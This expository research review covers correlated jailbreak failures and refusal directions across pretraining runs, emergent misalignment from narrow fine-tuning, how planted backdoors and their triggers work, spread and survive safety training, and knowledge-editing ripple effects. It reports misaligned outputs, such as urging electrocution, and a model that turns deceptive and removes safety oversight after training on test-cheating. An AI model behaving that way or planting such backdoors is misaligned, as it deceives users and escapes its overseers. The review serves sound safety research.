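Two pretraining runs with different seeds start from different weights and see the data in a different order. To test whether either difference explains the different failures, Chang and colleagues repeated one run twice from its original seed. The starting weights and data order were identical, but GPUs do not always perform the same calculation in exactly the same way. In a separate short test, runs from the same seed already had slightly different weights after the first training step. By the end of training, the repeated runs' weights were about 94% as far from the original run's weights as the weights of a run with a different seed were.

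Models from these three runs had an average correlation of 0.844. For the same data recipe, the average was 0.814 for runs with different seeds and 0.985 for copies of one run, so using the same seed raised the correlation only slightly. Two further runs each shared one thing with an earlier run, either the starting weights or the data order. Sharing either one had no detectable effect on the correlation.

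The reruns are strong evidence that sharing weights causes models to fail on the same jailbreaks. Two models with the same architecture, data, starting weights and safety training still fail on noticeably different jailbreaks if they come from separate pretraining runs. Only models that start safety training from the same pretrained weights have nearly identical failures.

### The refusal direction in separate runs

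Chang and colleagues also compared refusal directions in 12 models from three runs on the same data. Copies of the same run had very similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.95. Directions from different runs were almost at right angles, with an average of −0.02. Removing another run's direction from a model had almost no effect on its refusals.

But after they rotated one model's activations to match the other's as closely as possible, removing the other run's direction had on average 90% of the effect of removing the model's own. When they fitted the rotation to mismatched prompts, removing it had only 4% of the effect. Separate runs therefore seem to learn similar refusal mechanisms in different coordinates, as Gupta and colleagues' analysis would suggest.

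Models with similar mechanisms may fail on different jailbreaks because the same prompt activates refusal more strongly in one model than in the other. To test this, the researchers adjusted each prompt's activation along a model's own refusal direction to match that prompt's relative activation in a model from another run. This closed 49% of the gap between the correlation for separate runs and the correlation for copies of one run. Assigning the same values to the wrong prompts made the two models' profiles less alike.

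About half of the difference between these models' failures therefore depends on one number per prompt. This is causal evidence, but it comes from one data recipe and one layer. The other half could depend on other directions, other layers or what happens as the model writes its answer.

### Shared weights and shared weaknesses

Shared weights clearly matter, but the correlation of 0.984 is probably higher than it would be for most products built on the same pretrained model. The copies had the same safety training, with only the order of the examples changed. Companies that fine-tune a model on different data or for different purposes may change its weaknesses more, although the results in *One Leak Away* suggest that many would remain.

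The correlation of 0.779 between models trained on different data is also high, but these models still had the same architecture, size and safety training. Chang and colleagues repeated the experiment with other safety data, again giving both models in each pair the same data, and the gap between copies and separate runs stayed about the same. The experiment therefore does not measure how correlated models from different companies would be.

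Part of the correlation arises because some jailbreaks are stronger than others on almost any model, and some requests are harder to refuse. When the researchers estimated and removed both effects for the prompts built from templates, the gap between copies and separate runs grew from 0.210 to 0.525. Much of what separate runs have in common therefore comes from these general effects.

For someone who wants to know how often two models will fail together, however, the general differences still count. If the models' answers to a given prompt are independent, the fraction of prompts on which both fail is

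pₐpᵦ + rσₐσᵦ

where pₐ and pᵦ are their average failure rates, σₐ and σᵦ are the standard deviations of those rates across prompts, and r is the correlation between their profiles. The second term is the excess over what independence would predict. If the other quantities stay the same, replacing a copy with a model from another run reduces this excess by only about 18%, and changing the data as well reduces it by 21%. A separately trained model is therefore a better backup than a copy, but far from an independent one.

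The figures also depend on how the researchers counted refusals. Their automated judge missed many, and correcting for this lowered the average failure rate from 53% to 28%. When two of the researchers labelled 1,200 answers by hand, copies of the same run still had more similar failures than separate runs.

All these models are small by current standards. The gap between copies and separate runs was 0.204 at 150 million parameters, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at 1 billion. These sizes cover too narrow a range to predict the gap in models hundreds of times larger. Repeating the experiment at that scale would require several complete pretraining runs on the same data. Chang and colleagues cite an earlier project in which each run of a 7-billion-parameter model took about 15,000 GPU-hours.

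## Why can training on one narrow task change behaviour on unrelated topics?

Fine-tuning a model on a single subject can make it behave badly on many others. Betley and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025, called it emergent misalignment, and published a journal version of the work in *Nature* in January 2026. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code, which an attacker could exploit. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of the model's answers to questions unrelated to programming, in which it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make money quickly and argued for the eradication of humans.

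Researchers usually measure emergent misalignment by asking the fine-tuned model open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A second language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, which excludes gibberish. The measured rate depends heavily on the questions. Nadaf (2026) reports in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions but in only 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

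Training on secure code did not have this effect. Training on the same insecure code mostly did not either when the user's request explained that the code was for teaching security. The model learned to write identical code with and without that explanation, so the intent implied by the request must matter. However, the explanation does not always prevent the effect. When Nadaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B, the educational version led to misaligned answers 4.5% to 8.0% of the time, and the ordinary version 1.8% to 5.2%.

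Models trained on insecure code often gave incoherent answers, so Turner and colleagues built datasets of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless recommendations about extreme sports. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 14-billion-parameter model trained on such data could give misaligned answers 40% of the time while remaining 99% coherent. Even training a minimal addition to a single weight matrix could produce the effect.

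Wang and colleagues at OpenAI extended the experiments on GPT-4o to eight subjects, including law, car maintenance and mathematics. For each subject, they generated 6,000 questions with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. Only training on wrong answers, whether subtly or obviously wrong, caused broad misalignment. Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, when a grader rewarded it for wrong answers. The grader supplied only a score, so the model cannot have copied its misalignment from example answers.

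### Similar directions in separately trained models

If one internal signal controls misalignment on many topics, training that strengthens it on one topic should also affect behaviour on the others. Soligo and colleagues looked for such a signal in 2025 by applying the method used to find the refusal direction to a fine-tuned model's misaligned and aligned answers. Adding the direction they found to the original model made it misaligned, and removing it from models trained on different data made them more aligned. The directions found in different fine-tuned models were also similar, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8.

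This is causal evidence for a shared direction, but the similarity seems to depend on the kind of training data. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) compared directions in Olmo-3.1-32B, an open model. The medical and financial directions had an average similarity of 0.77, while the medical and insecure-code directions averaged −0.04. Format explains some of the difference. When the researchers rewrote the medical advice as small computer programs with the same content, the new direction in a Qwen model had a similarity of only 0.46 to the original one.

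Li and colleagues also removed directions from the Olmo model trained on bad medical advice. Removing the medical-advice direction lowered the model's rate of misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.28%. A repair designed for one fine-tuned model may therefore make another worse. The researchers did not report the effect of removing a random direction, so it is unclear how much of the rise is specific to the insecure-code direction.

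In *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, Giordani (2025) looked for a connection between insecure code and toxic conversation in a model that had not yet become misaligned. Giordani compared a pretrained Qwen coding model with the version its developers had trained to follow instructions, and found the main directions in which this training had changed the activations for each kind of text. The strongest direction for toxic conversations closely matched the second strongest for insecure code. Weakening this direction through training on code could therefore weaken safe behaviour in conversation. But Giordani did not alter the direction to test its effect, and learning to follow instructions changes how a model handles all text, so the match may have little to do with safety.

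### Persona features

Wang and colleagues propose that the shared signal represents a type of character. They broke GPT-4o's middle-layer activations down into 2.1 million features and selected the 1,000 whose activity increased most after training on wrong answers. They then added each one to the original model's activations and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. The most effective feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, so they named it the toxic persona feature. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Its activity separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in their main comparison.

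"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" attributes the spread of misalignment to the characters a model learns to imitate during pretraining, some of which are malicious. A malicious character is more likely to give bad advice, so when the fine-tuning data contains bad advice, strengthening the feature for that character helps the model predict it. The same feature affects text on other topics, so behaviour changes there too. After reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers, o3-mini sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona in its written reasoning, which fits this account.

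No single feature fully explains the misbehaviour, though. Adding the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend illegal acts more often but did not increase its factual errors, whereas adding a feature for sarcasm and satire did increase them. None of the features alone produced the same pattern of misbehaviour as any of the fine-tuned models.

Training on bad advice also weakens features associated with a helpful assistant. OpenAI's follow-up paper, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025), examined the features whose activity had fallen. The feature whose activity fell most is normally most active at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Restoring it brought misalignment below 1% in all the misaligned models, with incoherence also below 1%. Suppressing the most protective features in the original model often had little effect, so their loss alone does not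 explain emergent misalignment.

Nadaf tested whether a persona signal exists before any harmful fine-tuning. An unmodified Qwen2.5-14B processed the same answers after two system prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as careful, so any difference in the answers' activations had to come from the description. The main directions of this difference overlapped across four subjects, including code, about 650 times more than random directions would. Adding these directions to the unmodified model's activations produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time, while a random vector of the same size produced none.

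### Three models that share attention heads

Similar directions do not imply shared components, so *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (Haseeb and Tahir, 2026) compared the attention heads of three copies of Qwen2.5-3B, fine-tuned one each on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme-sports recommendations. On 168 questions outside the training subjects, the models gave misaligned answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time, respectively.

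For each copy, the researchers calculated a misalignment direction from 50 pairs of aligned and misaligned answers. They then copied the output of one attention head at a time from the fine-tuned model into the original model and measured

R = cos(h′, v) − cos(h, v)

where v is the misalignment direction, and h and h′ are the original model's activations before and after the copy. A high R means that the head's new output moves the original model towards misalignment. The researchers measured R at layer 23 of 36 and ranked the 368 heads in earlier layers.

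Three heads were in the top five for all three models. If each top five had been picked at random from the 368 heads, the expected number in common would be about 0.001. However, some overlap is likely for reasons unrelated to misalignment, because the models all started from the same checkpoint and heads just before layer 23 influence it most directly. Haseeb and Tahir also trained a copy on good medical advice, and its top heads would have been a useful comparison, but they did not report them.

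To test whether the heads affect behaviour, the researchers replaced the outputs of each fine-tuned model's top five heads with the original model's outputs while the fine-tuned model wrote its answers. As a control, they did the same with ten random sets of heads, each with as many heads in each layer as the top five. Each model answered nine test prompts 16 times under each condition.

| | Medical | Financial | Sports |
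|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned answers, fine-tuned model | 38.9% | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Misaligned answers, top five heads restored | 22.9% | 12.5% | 11.1% |
| Misaligned answers, random heads restored (average) | 33.5% | 55.3% | 42.6% |
| Coherent answers out of 144, fine-tuned model | 109 | 118 | 113 |
| Coherent answers out of 144, top five heads restored | 115 | 132 | 132 |

In every model, restoring the top five heads reduced misalignment more than restoring any of the ten random sets of heads. The evidence is strong for the financial and sports models but weaker for the medical model, where the advantage over random heads was 10.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 20.2) and more than half of the misalignment remained. Other components must therefore contribute, especially in the medical model.

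Each model's top five includes two heads that are not common to all three, so this experiment does not isolate the shared heads. Haseeb and Tahir tested those separately by moving their outputs between the fine-tuned models. They measured how much more probable a model found a fixed misaligned answer than a fixed aligned one. Let S be this preference in an intact fine-tuned model, S₀ the preference when its three shared heads have the original model's outputs, and Sₐ the preference when they have another fine-tuned model's outputs. The transplant recovers this fraction of the heads' effect:

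(Sₐ − S₀) / (S − S₀)

A value of 1 means the transplanted outputs work as well as the model's own. The average was 0.59 when the medical model's outputs went into the financial model, 0.83 when they went into the sports model, and between 0.98 and 1.19 for the other four combinations. The three heads therefore seem to do similar work in all three models, although the researchers did not test transplants while the models were writing their own answers.

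Nine test prompts are too few to show how large these effects generally are. All the fixed answers came from the medical model. A check on 30 mathematics questions is also weak evidence that other abilities were intact. A more basic limitation is that the models share a common checkpoint. Chang and colleagues found that separately pretrained models can have similar refusal mechanisms in different coordinates, so another model might use different heads for emergent misalignment even if the mechanism were much the same.

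### Why training produces a broad change

A shared mechanism explains how a narrow lesson can spread, but a model could in principle learn to give bad medical advice without changing its other behaviour. In 2026, Soligo and colleagues argued that broad misalignment is easier to learn and more stable than narrow misalignment. The training data gives some reason to expect this, since every example favours harmful answers and none penalises them on other subjects. To learn only the narrow behaviour, the model also has to distinguish the training subject from everything else.

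Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for a narrower solution by varying the learning-rate schedule while training Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice. No schedule produced much better alignment at the same or lower training loss. On the largest sets of questions, the difference in alignment was at most about 5 points out of 100. In most of their other fine-tunes, misalignment also increased as the model fitted its training data better. But the schedules may all have led to the same solution, so the experiment does not rule out a narrow one.

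A model's activations before fine-tuning help predict which questions will get misaligned answers afterwards. Zhang and colleagues used the activations that each question produced before fine-tuning to predict alignment scores afterwards, and explained 20% to 50% of the variation between questions. Li and colleagues found a simpler predictor. The closer a question's activations were to the average activations of the training data, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73. The researchers averaged the scores of up to 20 questions at a time and chose the layer with the strongest correlation, so the relationship is probably weaker for individual questions.

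Li and colleagues argue that this contradicts the persona account, because a model that had adopted an evil character should behave badly whatever the question. When they instructed four original models to be evil, the correlation averaged only −0.08, compared with −0.75 for fine-tuned versions of the same models. But the individual correlations ranged from −0.66 in Olmo to +0.69 in Gemma. A persona feature could also be more active on some questions than others. If its activation depends on how similar a question is to the training data, the two accounts would be compatible.

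Giordani suggests instead that fine-tuning erodes earlier safety training and the pretrained model's behaviour returns. The pretrained model and the one fine-tuned on insecure code assigned similar probabilities to a harmful answer, while the instruction-trained model assigned it a very low probability. But Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version did. Zhang and colleagues found only a weak correlation, averaging about 0.30, between the scores of pretrained and misaligned models on the same questions. The loss of safety training is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. It is more plausible that fine-tuning erodes the helpful assistant's character, given the features that OpenAI found to be less active.

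### Differences between models and behaviours

Emergent misalignment varies widely between models. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. They excluded questions on the subject of the training data. If a model misbehaves at rate r before training and r′ afterwards, their score is

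(r′ − r) / (1 − r)

which is the fraction of the possible increase that occurred. The average score ranged from 0.565 in Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 in Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relationship to size. Both extremes need caution. Ministral also lost 6.7 percentage points on tests of ability, so some of its bad answers may reflect lower competence. The fine-tuning method did not reach an important part of Qwen3.8's unusual architecture, which might explain why its behaviour hardly changed.

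Models that appear equally misaligned can also misbehave in different ways. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tunes with identical scores on the original eight questions, the behaviour that differed most within each pair differed by a median of 0.28, compared with about 0.07 expected from sampling error alone. Models trained on insecure code scored zero on the original questions when averaged over the eight models, yet the training raised the discrimination score by 0.18. These differences are hard to reconcile with a single switch that turns on all misbehaviour.

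Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of cheating in programming tests. The resulting model scored 0% on their main test of misalignment, but it became more deceptive and more likely to remove safety oversight when this helped it with a task. The toxic persona feature was more active in it than in a model trained on honest solutions.

Superficial features of the text also affect misalignment. Li and colleagues found that putting the advice in the training data into code, while keeping its content, substantially reduced misalignment. When they added one or a few random tokens to the end of each test question, the average harmfulness of the answers to a single question typically varied by 52 to 74 points out of 100, depending on the tokens.

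### Reversing and preventing the effect

A small amount of good data can reverse emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and trained it on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each, after which only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Training it on correct health advice instead left 0.5% misaligned, even though the advice had nothing to do with programming. This suggests that the correction, like the misalignment, spreads through something the subjects share. But the model retrained on health advice ended up more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, so the narrow habit can partly survive when the broad misalignment is nearly gone.

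Monitoring a model's activations may give an earlier warning than checking its answers. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect training data, mild misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero.

Nadaf prevented the effect by removing the persona directions from Qwen2.5-14B's activations throughout fine-tuning, which reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%. Removing the same number of random directions left the rate at 27.5%. This is some of the best evidence that narrow training causes broad misalignment through structure that already exists in the model. However, the model also failed to learn the bad advice in its training data. The intervention may have removed its capacity to represent any kind of bad character, or prevented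 it from learning the narrow task at all.

How much an intervention reduces misalignment depends on its timing and method. When Nadaf removed the directions only after training, misalignment fell by 36%, which could mean that the trained model had other ways to produce it or that the later intervention was weaker. Preventing the weights from changing along the directions had almost no effect. Editing the weights after training also failed, because adding the persona signal back restored misalignment as easily as before.

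Other attempts had mixed results. Casademunt and colleagues reduced misalignment about tenfold by removing selected directions during fine-tuning, but they needed an already misaligned model to find those directions. Drake and Eberstadt pushed a 7-billion-parameter model away from a persona direction during training, and misaligned answers rose from 24% to 51%. They attribute the rise to the optimiser compensating for the push. Domingues and colleagues point out that some interventions only hide the problem, so that a model passes standard tests but misbehaves when a trigger appears.

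## Do backdoors use a model's ordinary circuits, and do they spread?

A backdoor is a behaviour planted in training that appears only when a trigger is in the input. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), a small model learns to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer, but to agree with the user's suggestion if the question begins with a certain phrase. Attack success is the fraction of triggered prompts that produce the planted behaviour, and clean accuracy is the fraction of ordinary prompts that the model answers correctly. A well-hidden backdoor has attack success near 100% and leaves clean accuracy unchanged, so testers are unlikely to find it without guessing the trigger.

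If a backdoor had its own circuit, a developer could remove it without harming anything else. But removing a backdoor that uses the model's ordinary circuits could damage normal behaviour, and the backdoor's effects might spread. A backdoor can spread to triggers or behaviours that nobody planted, or to other models derived from the one that contains it.

### A harmless backdoor in the Gaperon models

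Much of the evidence about how backdoors work comes from Gaperon, a family of English-French language models whose developers planted harmless backdoors during pretraining. One sequence of three Latin words makes the model continue an English text in French, and another makes it continue in German. The triggers work up to 99% of the time, and software can identify the output language. The developers of Apertus, another open model family, also included a trigger for German replies in its training data, but Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, could not activate it reliably. They suspect that the 50 poisoned conversations, each repeated twice, were too few.

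Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, asked whether Gaperon's triggers use the attention heads that normally represent the output language. They followed English passages with either a real trigger or a fake one made of other Latin words. They then copied each head's average output from the real-trigger runs into a fake-trigger run and measured

Δ = log p(y, with the copied output) − log p(y, without it)

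where p(y) is the probability of the correct first token of the French or German continuation. The ten heads with the highest Δ were the trigger heads. To find the ordinary language heads, they repeated the procedure without triggers, copying outputs from runs with a French or German passage into runs with an English one.

In the 8-billion-parameter model, five of the ten French trigger heads were also French language heads, a Jaccard index of 5/15, or 0.33. For German, six heads were shared, an index of 0.43. Across models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, the index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, compared with less than 0.01 for random sets of ten.

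Random sets are an easy baseline to beat, because heads near the output may influence the next word in many unrelated tasks. The outputs of the shared heads are more informative. In each model, the researchers compared the most strongly shared head's average output after a trigger with its average output after ordinary text in the same language. The cosine similarity was between 0.37 and 0.80, except for French in the smallest model, where it was 0.13. The similarity between the head's French and German outputs was much closer to zero. In most cases, the head therefore seems to play a similar role whether a trigger or the surrounding text determines the language.

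Removing the shared heads made German text harder to predict both after the trigger and after ordinary German, as one would expect if shared parts make the two fail together. But in the two larger models, it had almost no effect on predicting French, either after the trigger or after ordinary French. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that these models have other ways to produce French because they saw so much of it in training.

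### Separate in the middle, shared at the output

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun et al., 2026) traces the French backdoor through all 32 layers of the 8-billion-parameter model. In layers 3 to 7, many attention heads gather information about the trigger at its last token, and no single head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect. The signal then stays at that position through the middle layers, and the MLP block in the last layer turns it into a preference for French words.

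To measure each component's contribution, the researchers replaced the trigger with noise and restored one component's output from a normal triggered run. If F is the average score of a set of French words minus the average score of a set of English ones, the component's contribution is

(F with the component restored − F with noise) / (F with the trigger − F with noise)

F was typically about 5.5 with the trigger and −0.9 with noise. The last MLP block contributed about 63% of this difference, which alone would raise F from −0.9 to about 3.1.

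In many of the middle layers, a classifier trained to distinguish French from English activations labelled the triggered text as English. Corrupting the last trigger token's activation at any layer still stopped the switch to French, so the signal was present. Kulumba and colleagues describe this hidden signal as at right angles to the model's ordinary French direction. The evidence for this is weak, since different pairs of sentences gave inconsistent French directions in these layers. A safer conclusion is that the signal takes a form that language classifiers do not detect.

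This result is compatible with the overlap that Lasnier and colleagues found. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the heads that most clearly served both the French trigger and ordinary French were in layers 27 and 30, after the layers where the signal is hidden. The backdoor therefore appears to be separate from ordinary language processing in the middle of the model and to join it near the output. The studies differ on which late components matter most, since Kulumba and colleagues found that attention in the last layers contributed little. But ablating the shared heads barely affected French in the 8-billion-parameter model, which makes sense if the last MLP block is mainly responsible for producing French.

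Antoun and colleagues broke the activations down into features to find which ones control the language switch. Halfway through the 8-billion-parameter model, features in the outputs of attention heads and MLP blocks identified the triggers perfectly, but adding them to ordinary prompts almost never changed the language. Removing selected features from the residual stream reduced French output after the French trigger from 82% to 3%, and German output after the German trigger from 92% to zero. In the last layer, features associated with French only reflected the language already chosen, and removing them did not stop the switch. Finding features that reliably detect a backdoor may therefore not help remove it.

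The backdoor's whole signal passes through the last trigger token, so corrupting that position can disable the backdoor. But ordinary information passes through it too, and doing so sometimes made the model write nonsense. Kulumba and colleagues did not measure this harm on a large scale. Removing individual features is more selective, but finding the right ones required examples of the trigger, which someone auditing an unfamiliar model would not have.

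### Backdoors that appear easy to remove

*SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reaches a different conclusion about backdoors planted by fine-tuning. Its method learns two on-off switches for every neuron. One set selects a clean subnetwork that should behave normally with or without the trigger. The other selects a small backdoor circuit that should produce the planted behaviour when the trigger is present. The training objective penalises overlap between the two.

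The experiments covered three backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. One made the model refuse ordinary requests, one made it answer harmful requests, and one made it misclassify news. The clean subnetworks left out only 0.08% to 0.42% of the neurons. For the refusal backdoor in Llama, leaving out 0.42% reduced attack success from 100% to zero, while accuracy on a broad knowledge test fell only from 68.8% to 67.2%. The news backdoor was harder to remove from Llama and still succeeded 30% of the time on articles from a different source.

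Yu and colleagues' evidence supports the claim that some backdoors depend on a few neurons that the model can do without. They conclude more broadly that backdoors have specialised circuits separate from the model's normal abilities. But their search was designed to find separate circuits, and the circuit that could run a backdoor alone was not separate. For the refusal backdoor, this circuit contained about 1.7% of the neurons in Llama and 6.8% in Qwen, and nearly all of those neurons were also in the clean subnetwork. As in Gaperon, a small dedicated part seems to work through the model's ordinary circuits.

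### Triggers that nobody planted

The Gaperon developers planted the three Latin words in one order, but other orders also work. Kulumba and colleagues tested all six orders with the French trigger. The original order succeeded 98.9% of the time, four others 96.2% to 96.6%, and the complete reversal 69.8%. Scrambling the tokens within and between the words nearly always broke the trigger. The early heads probably assemble each word first and then add the results, so word order would matter little.

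This is clear evidence of spread, but only to close variants of the original trigger. A backdoor can also arise by generalisation, without any example of its trigger in the training data. Betley and colleagues called this an inductive backdoor in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025). They trained a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator in the second film. When a prompt gave the year as 1984, the setting of the first film, the model adopted the murderous goals of that film's Terminator. This backdoor must have depended on ordinary knowledge of the films from pretraining. A developer would not have found any triggers or harmful examples in the fine-tuning data.

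### Behaviours that nobody planted

A trigger can also activate behaviour its author did not choose. When Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code only after a trigger, the model showed broad misalignment on other subjects. The misalignment also appeared only after the trigger, so it stayed hidden in ordinary use.

*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues, 2026) mentions a similar case. A model trained to give dangerous advice when the prompt named a particular country also became willing to answer harmful requests, which it had not been trained to do. The paper mentions this only in passing, so it is weak evidence of how often such effects occur.

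There is even less evidence that backdoors change behaviour when the trigger is absent. In the SafeSeek experiments, planting the refusal backdoor in Qwen lowered its accuracy on mathematics questions from 90.0% to 80.3%, and removing the backdoor's neurons raised it to 86.3%. The same backdoor did not change Llama's score. Fine-tuning can reduce mathematical ability for many reasons. Comparing the backdoored Qwen with a copy fine-tuned on the same data without the trigger would show whether the backdoor was responsible.

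### Models derived from a backdoored one

Fine-tuned models can inherit backdoors as well as weaknesses to jailbreaks. In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three backdoored models on clean data. Average attack success fell from at least 95% to 41% in Mistral-7B and to about 90% in Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Whether a backdoor persisted depended strongly on its trigger. In Mistral, fine-tuning almost eliminated a backdoor with a one-word trigger, but one triggered by a whole paragraph still worked every time. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) had already found that backdoors could survive standard safety training.

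These models kept most of their original weights, so the backdoors' persistence is unsurprising. Merging a backdoored model with others might damage the circuit, and a new model trained on its answers might never learn it, so we can infer little from these results about whether a backdoor would survive either process.

### Do different backdoors share parts?

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for features common to several backdoors in Qwen3-8B. For each backdoor, they ran the same triggered prompts through the original and backdoored models and listed the ten features whose activity changed most. Five features appeared on at least two of the first three lists. This overlap alone is weak evidence because some features might change after any fine-tuning, so they also suppressed each feature in models with four other backdoors. The table gives the reported reduction in attack success, in per cent.

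| Planted behaviour | Feature A | Feature B | Feature C | Feature D | Feature E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing ordinary requests | 0 | 100 | 44 | 68 | 30 |
| Dangerous advice for one country | 14 | 81 | 79 | 8 | 65 |
| Misjudging sentiment, planted by fine-tuning | 0 | 0 | 96 | 4 | 0 |
| Misjudging sentiment, planted by editing weights | 22 | 5 | 42 | 7 | 3 |

Several features affect more than one backdoor, but none controls them all. The two sentiment backdoors respond differently, so how someone plants a backdoor may affect which parts of the model it uses. The main results include no comparison with random features, so the smaller reductions are hard to interpret.

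The shared features are also only moderately useful for detection. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a detector on one backdoor and tested it on others. Across six models, it scored a random triggered prompt above a random clean one 60% to 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) planted eight backdoors in the same model, each with its own trigger of three rare words. Two changed the output language, two changed the tone, two changed the text to capitals or lower case, and two produced a fixed sentence. The researchers then trained the model to ignore one trigger at a time and measured whether the other backdoors still worked.

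In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French one. Training on clean text for the same length of time had no such effect. The fixed-sentence backdoors almost always survived the removal of other backdoors, but removing the fixed-sentence backdoors weakened some of the others. In Gaperon, removing either of the original language backdoors removed the other, and removing a lower-case backdoor planted later weakened both.

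To explain which backdoors fail together, Bouger and colleagues measured how much each removal changed every attention head and MLP block on prompts containing the surviving backdoor's trigger. If removing one backdoor changes the components by s₁ to sₙ, and removing the surviving backdoor directly changes them by t₁ to tₙ, the distance between the two removals is

|s₁ − t₁| + |s₂ − t₂| + … + |sₙ − tₙ|

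The surviving backdoor worked less often as this distance shrank. In the Llama and Qwen models, the average rank correlation between distance and attack success was 0.88 to 0.95. But the correlation includes many steps from the same training runs, and both quantities could fall together during a run. The distance also measures only how much each component changed, so two removals could be a small distance apart even if they changed the same components in different ways.

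A simpler explanation, which Bouger and colleagues acknowledge, is that the model learned to ignore any sequence of three strange words. It can't be the whole explanation, because the fixed-sentence backdoors had triggers of the same form and mostly survived. A test with triggers of different lengths and styles would show how much of the effect comes from parts that the planted behaviours share.

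### Using known backdoors to remove unknown ones

In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin and colleagues propose a defence that doesn't require knowing the attacker's trigger. The defender first plants two new backdoors that produce the same harmless reply, and trains the model to represent their triggers similarly in the last layer. In experiments, the attacker's trigger then began to produce the harmless reply too. Next, the defender trains the model to answer normally when the two known triggers are present, which also removes most of the unknown backdoor's effect.

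After this treatment, average attack success was 2.9% in Llama, 4.4% in Qwen and 5.9% in Mistral. Accuracy on the sentiment task used for these tests hardly changed.

Lin and colleagues' method partly creates the grouping of old and new backdoors that they describe as a natural tendency. Their training pulls the two known triggers together. Also, once every trigger produces the same reply, the last-layer activations that determine that reply should become more similar.

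Ablation suggests that the defence works by making the attacker's backdoor depend on parts it shares with other backdoors, which become a new single point of failure. In a backdoored Qwen model, the researchers disabled individual attention heads in the layers that mattered most to the attacker's trigger. This reduced the trigger's success by 40% on average before they added the known backdoors, and by 94% afterwards. The most important layer also moved from 18 to 4, where the added backdoors were concentrated.

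The method was less effective when the trigger was a type of sentence structure, and the backdoor still succeeded 23% of the time. Bouger and colleagues point out that an attacker could design a backdoor whose removal requires unusual changes to the model, so that it would survive the removal of known backdoors.

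## Why does editing one fact disturb others?

Retraining a large model to correct one outdated fact is expensive, so researchers have developed knowledge editing, which directly changes a small part of the model's weights. A developer might edit a model so that it completes "Lionel Messi plays for" with "Inter Miami" instead of "Paris Saint-Germain". But the edited weights also help produce other facts, and they are usually in MLP blocks that the model uses for many unrelated tasks.

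Researchers use the term "ripple effects" for the wider consequences of an edit. An edit can fail to update other facts that should change with it. For example, after an edit to Messi's team, the model may still give his old league and country of residence. The term also covers edits that change facts that should have stayed the same.

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced RippleEdits, a benchmark that focuses on the first problem. It contains edits to 2,000 recent facts, 1,000 random facts and 1,000 facts about popular subjects. The answers to four kinds of test question should reflect the edit. For example, if an edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, the model should also name Prince as that person's sibling. It should also answer correctly when a question uses another name for Prince or requires a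 second step, such as finding the new sibling's profession. Two other kinds of question test whether the model's answers about Prince's existing siblings and other facts about him, such as who his mother is, stay the same.

Both problems were severe, even though the researchers counted only successful edits and questions that the model could handle beforehand. After they edited facts about popular subjects in LLaMA-7B with a widely used method called ROME, the model correctly answered 22.0% of the questions about logical consequences and retained only 20.6% of the other facts about the subject. Questions that used another name for the subject were much easier, with at least 86.8% answered correctly in every setting.

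Only a minority of failures happened because an edit had too little effect. In a sample of 200 failures from LLaMA edited with ROME, the model gave its old answer 20.5% of the time. In the rest, it avoided answering, with text such as "unknown", or wrote something wrong or unrelated.

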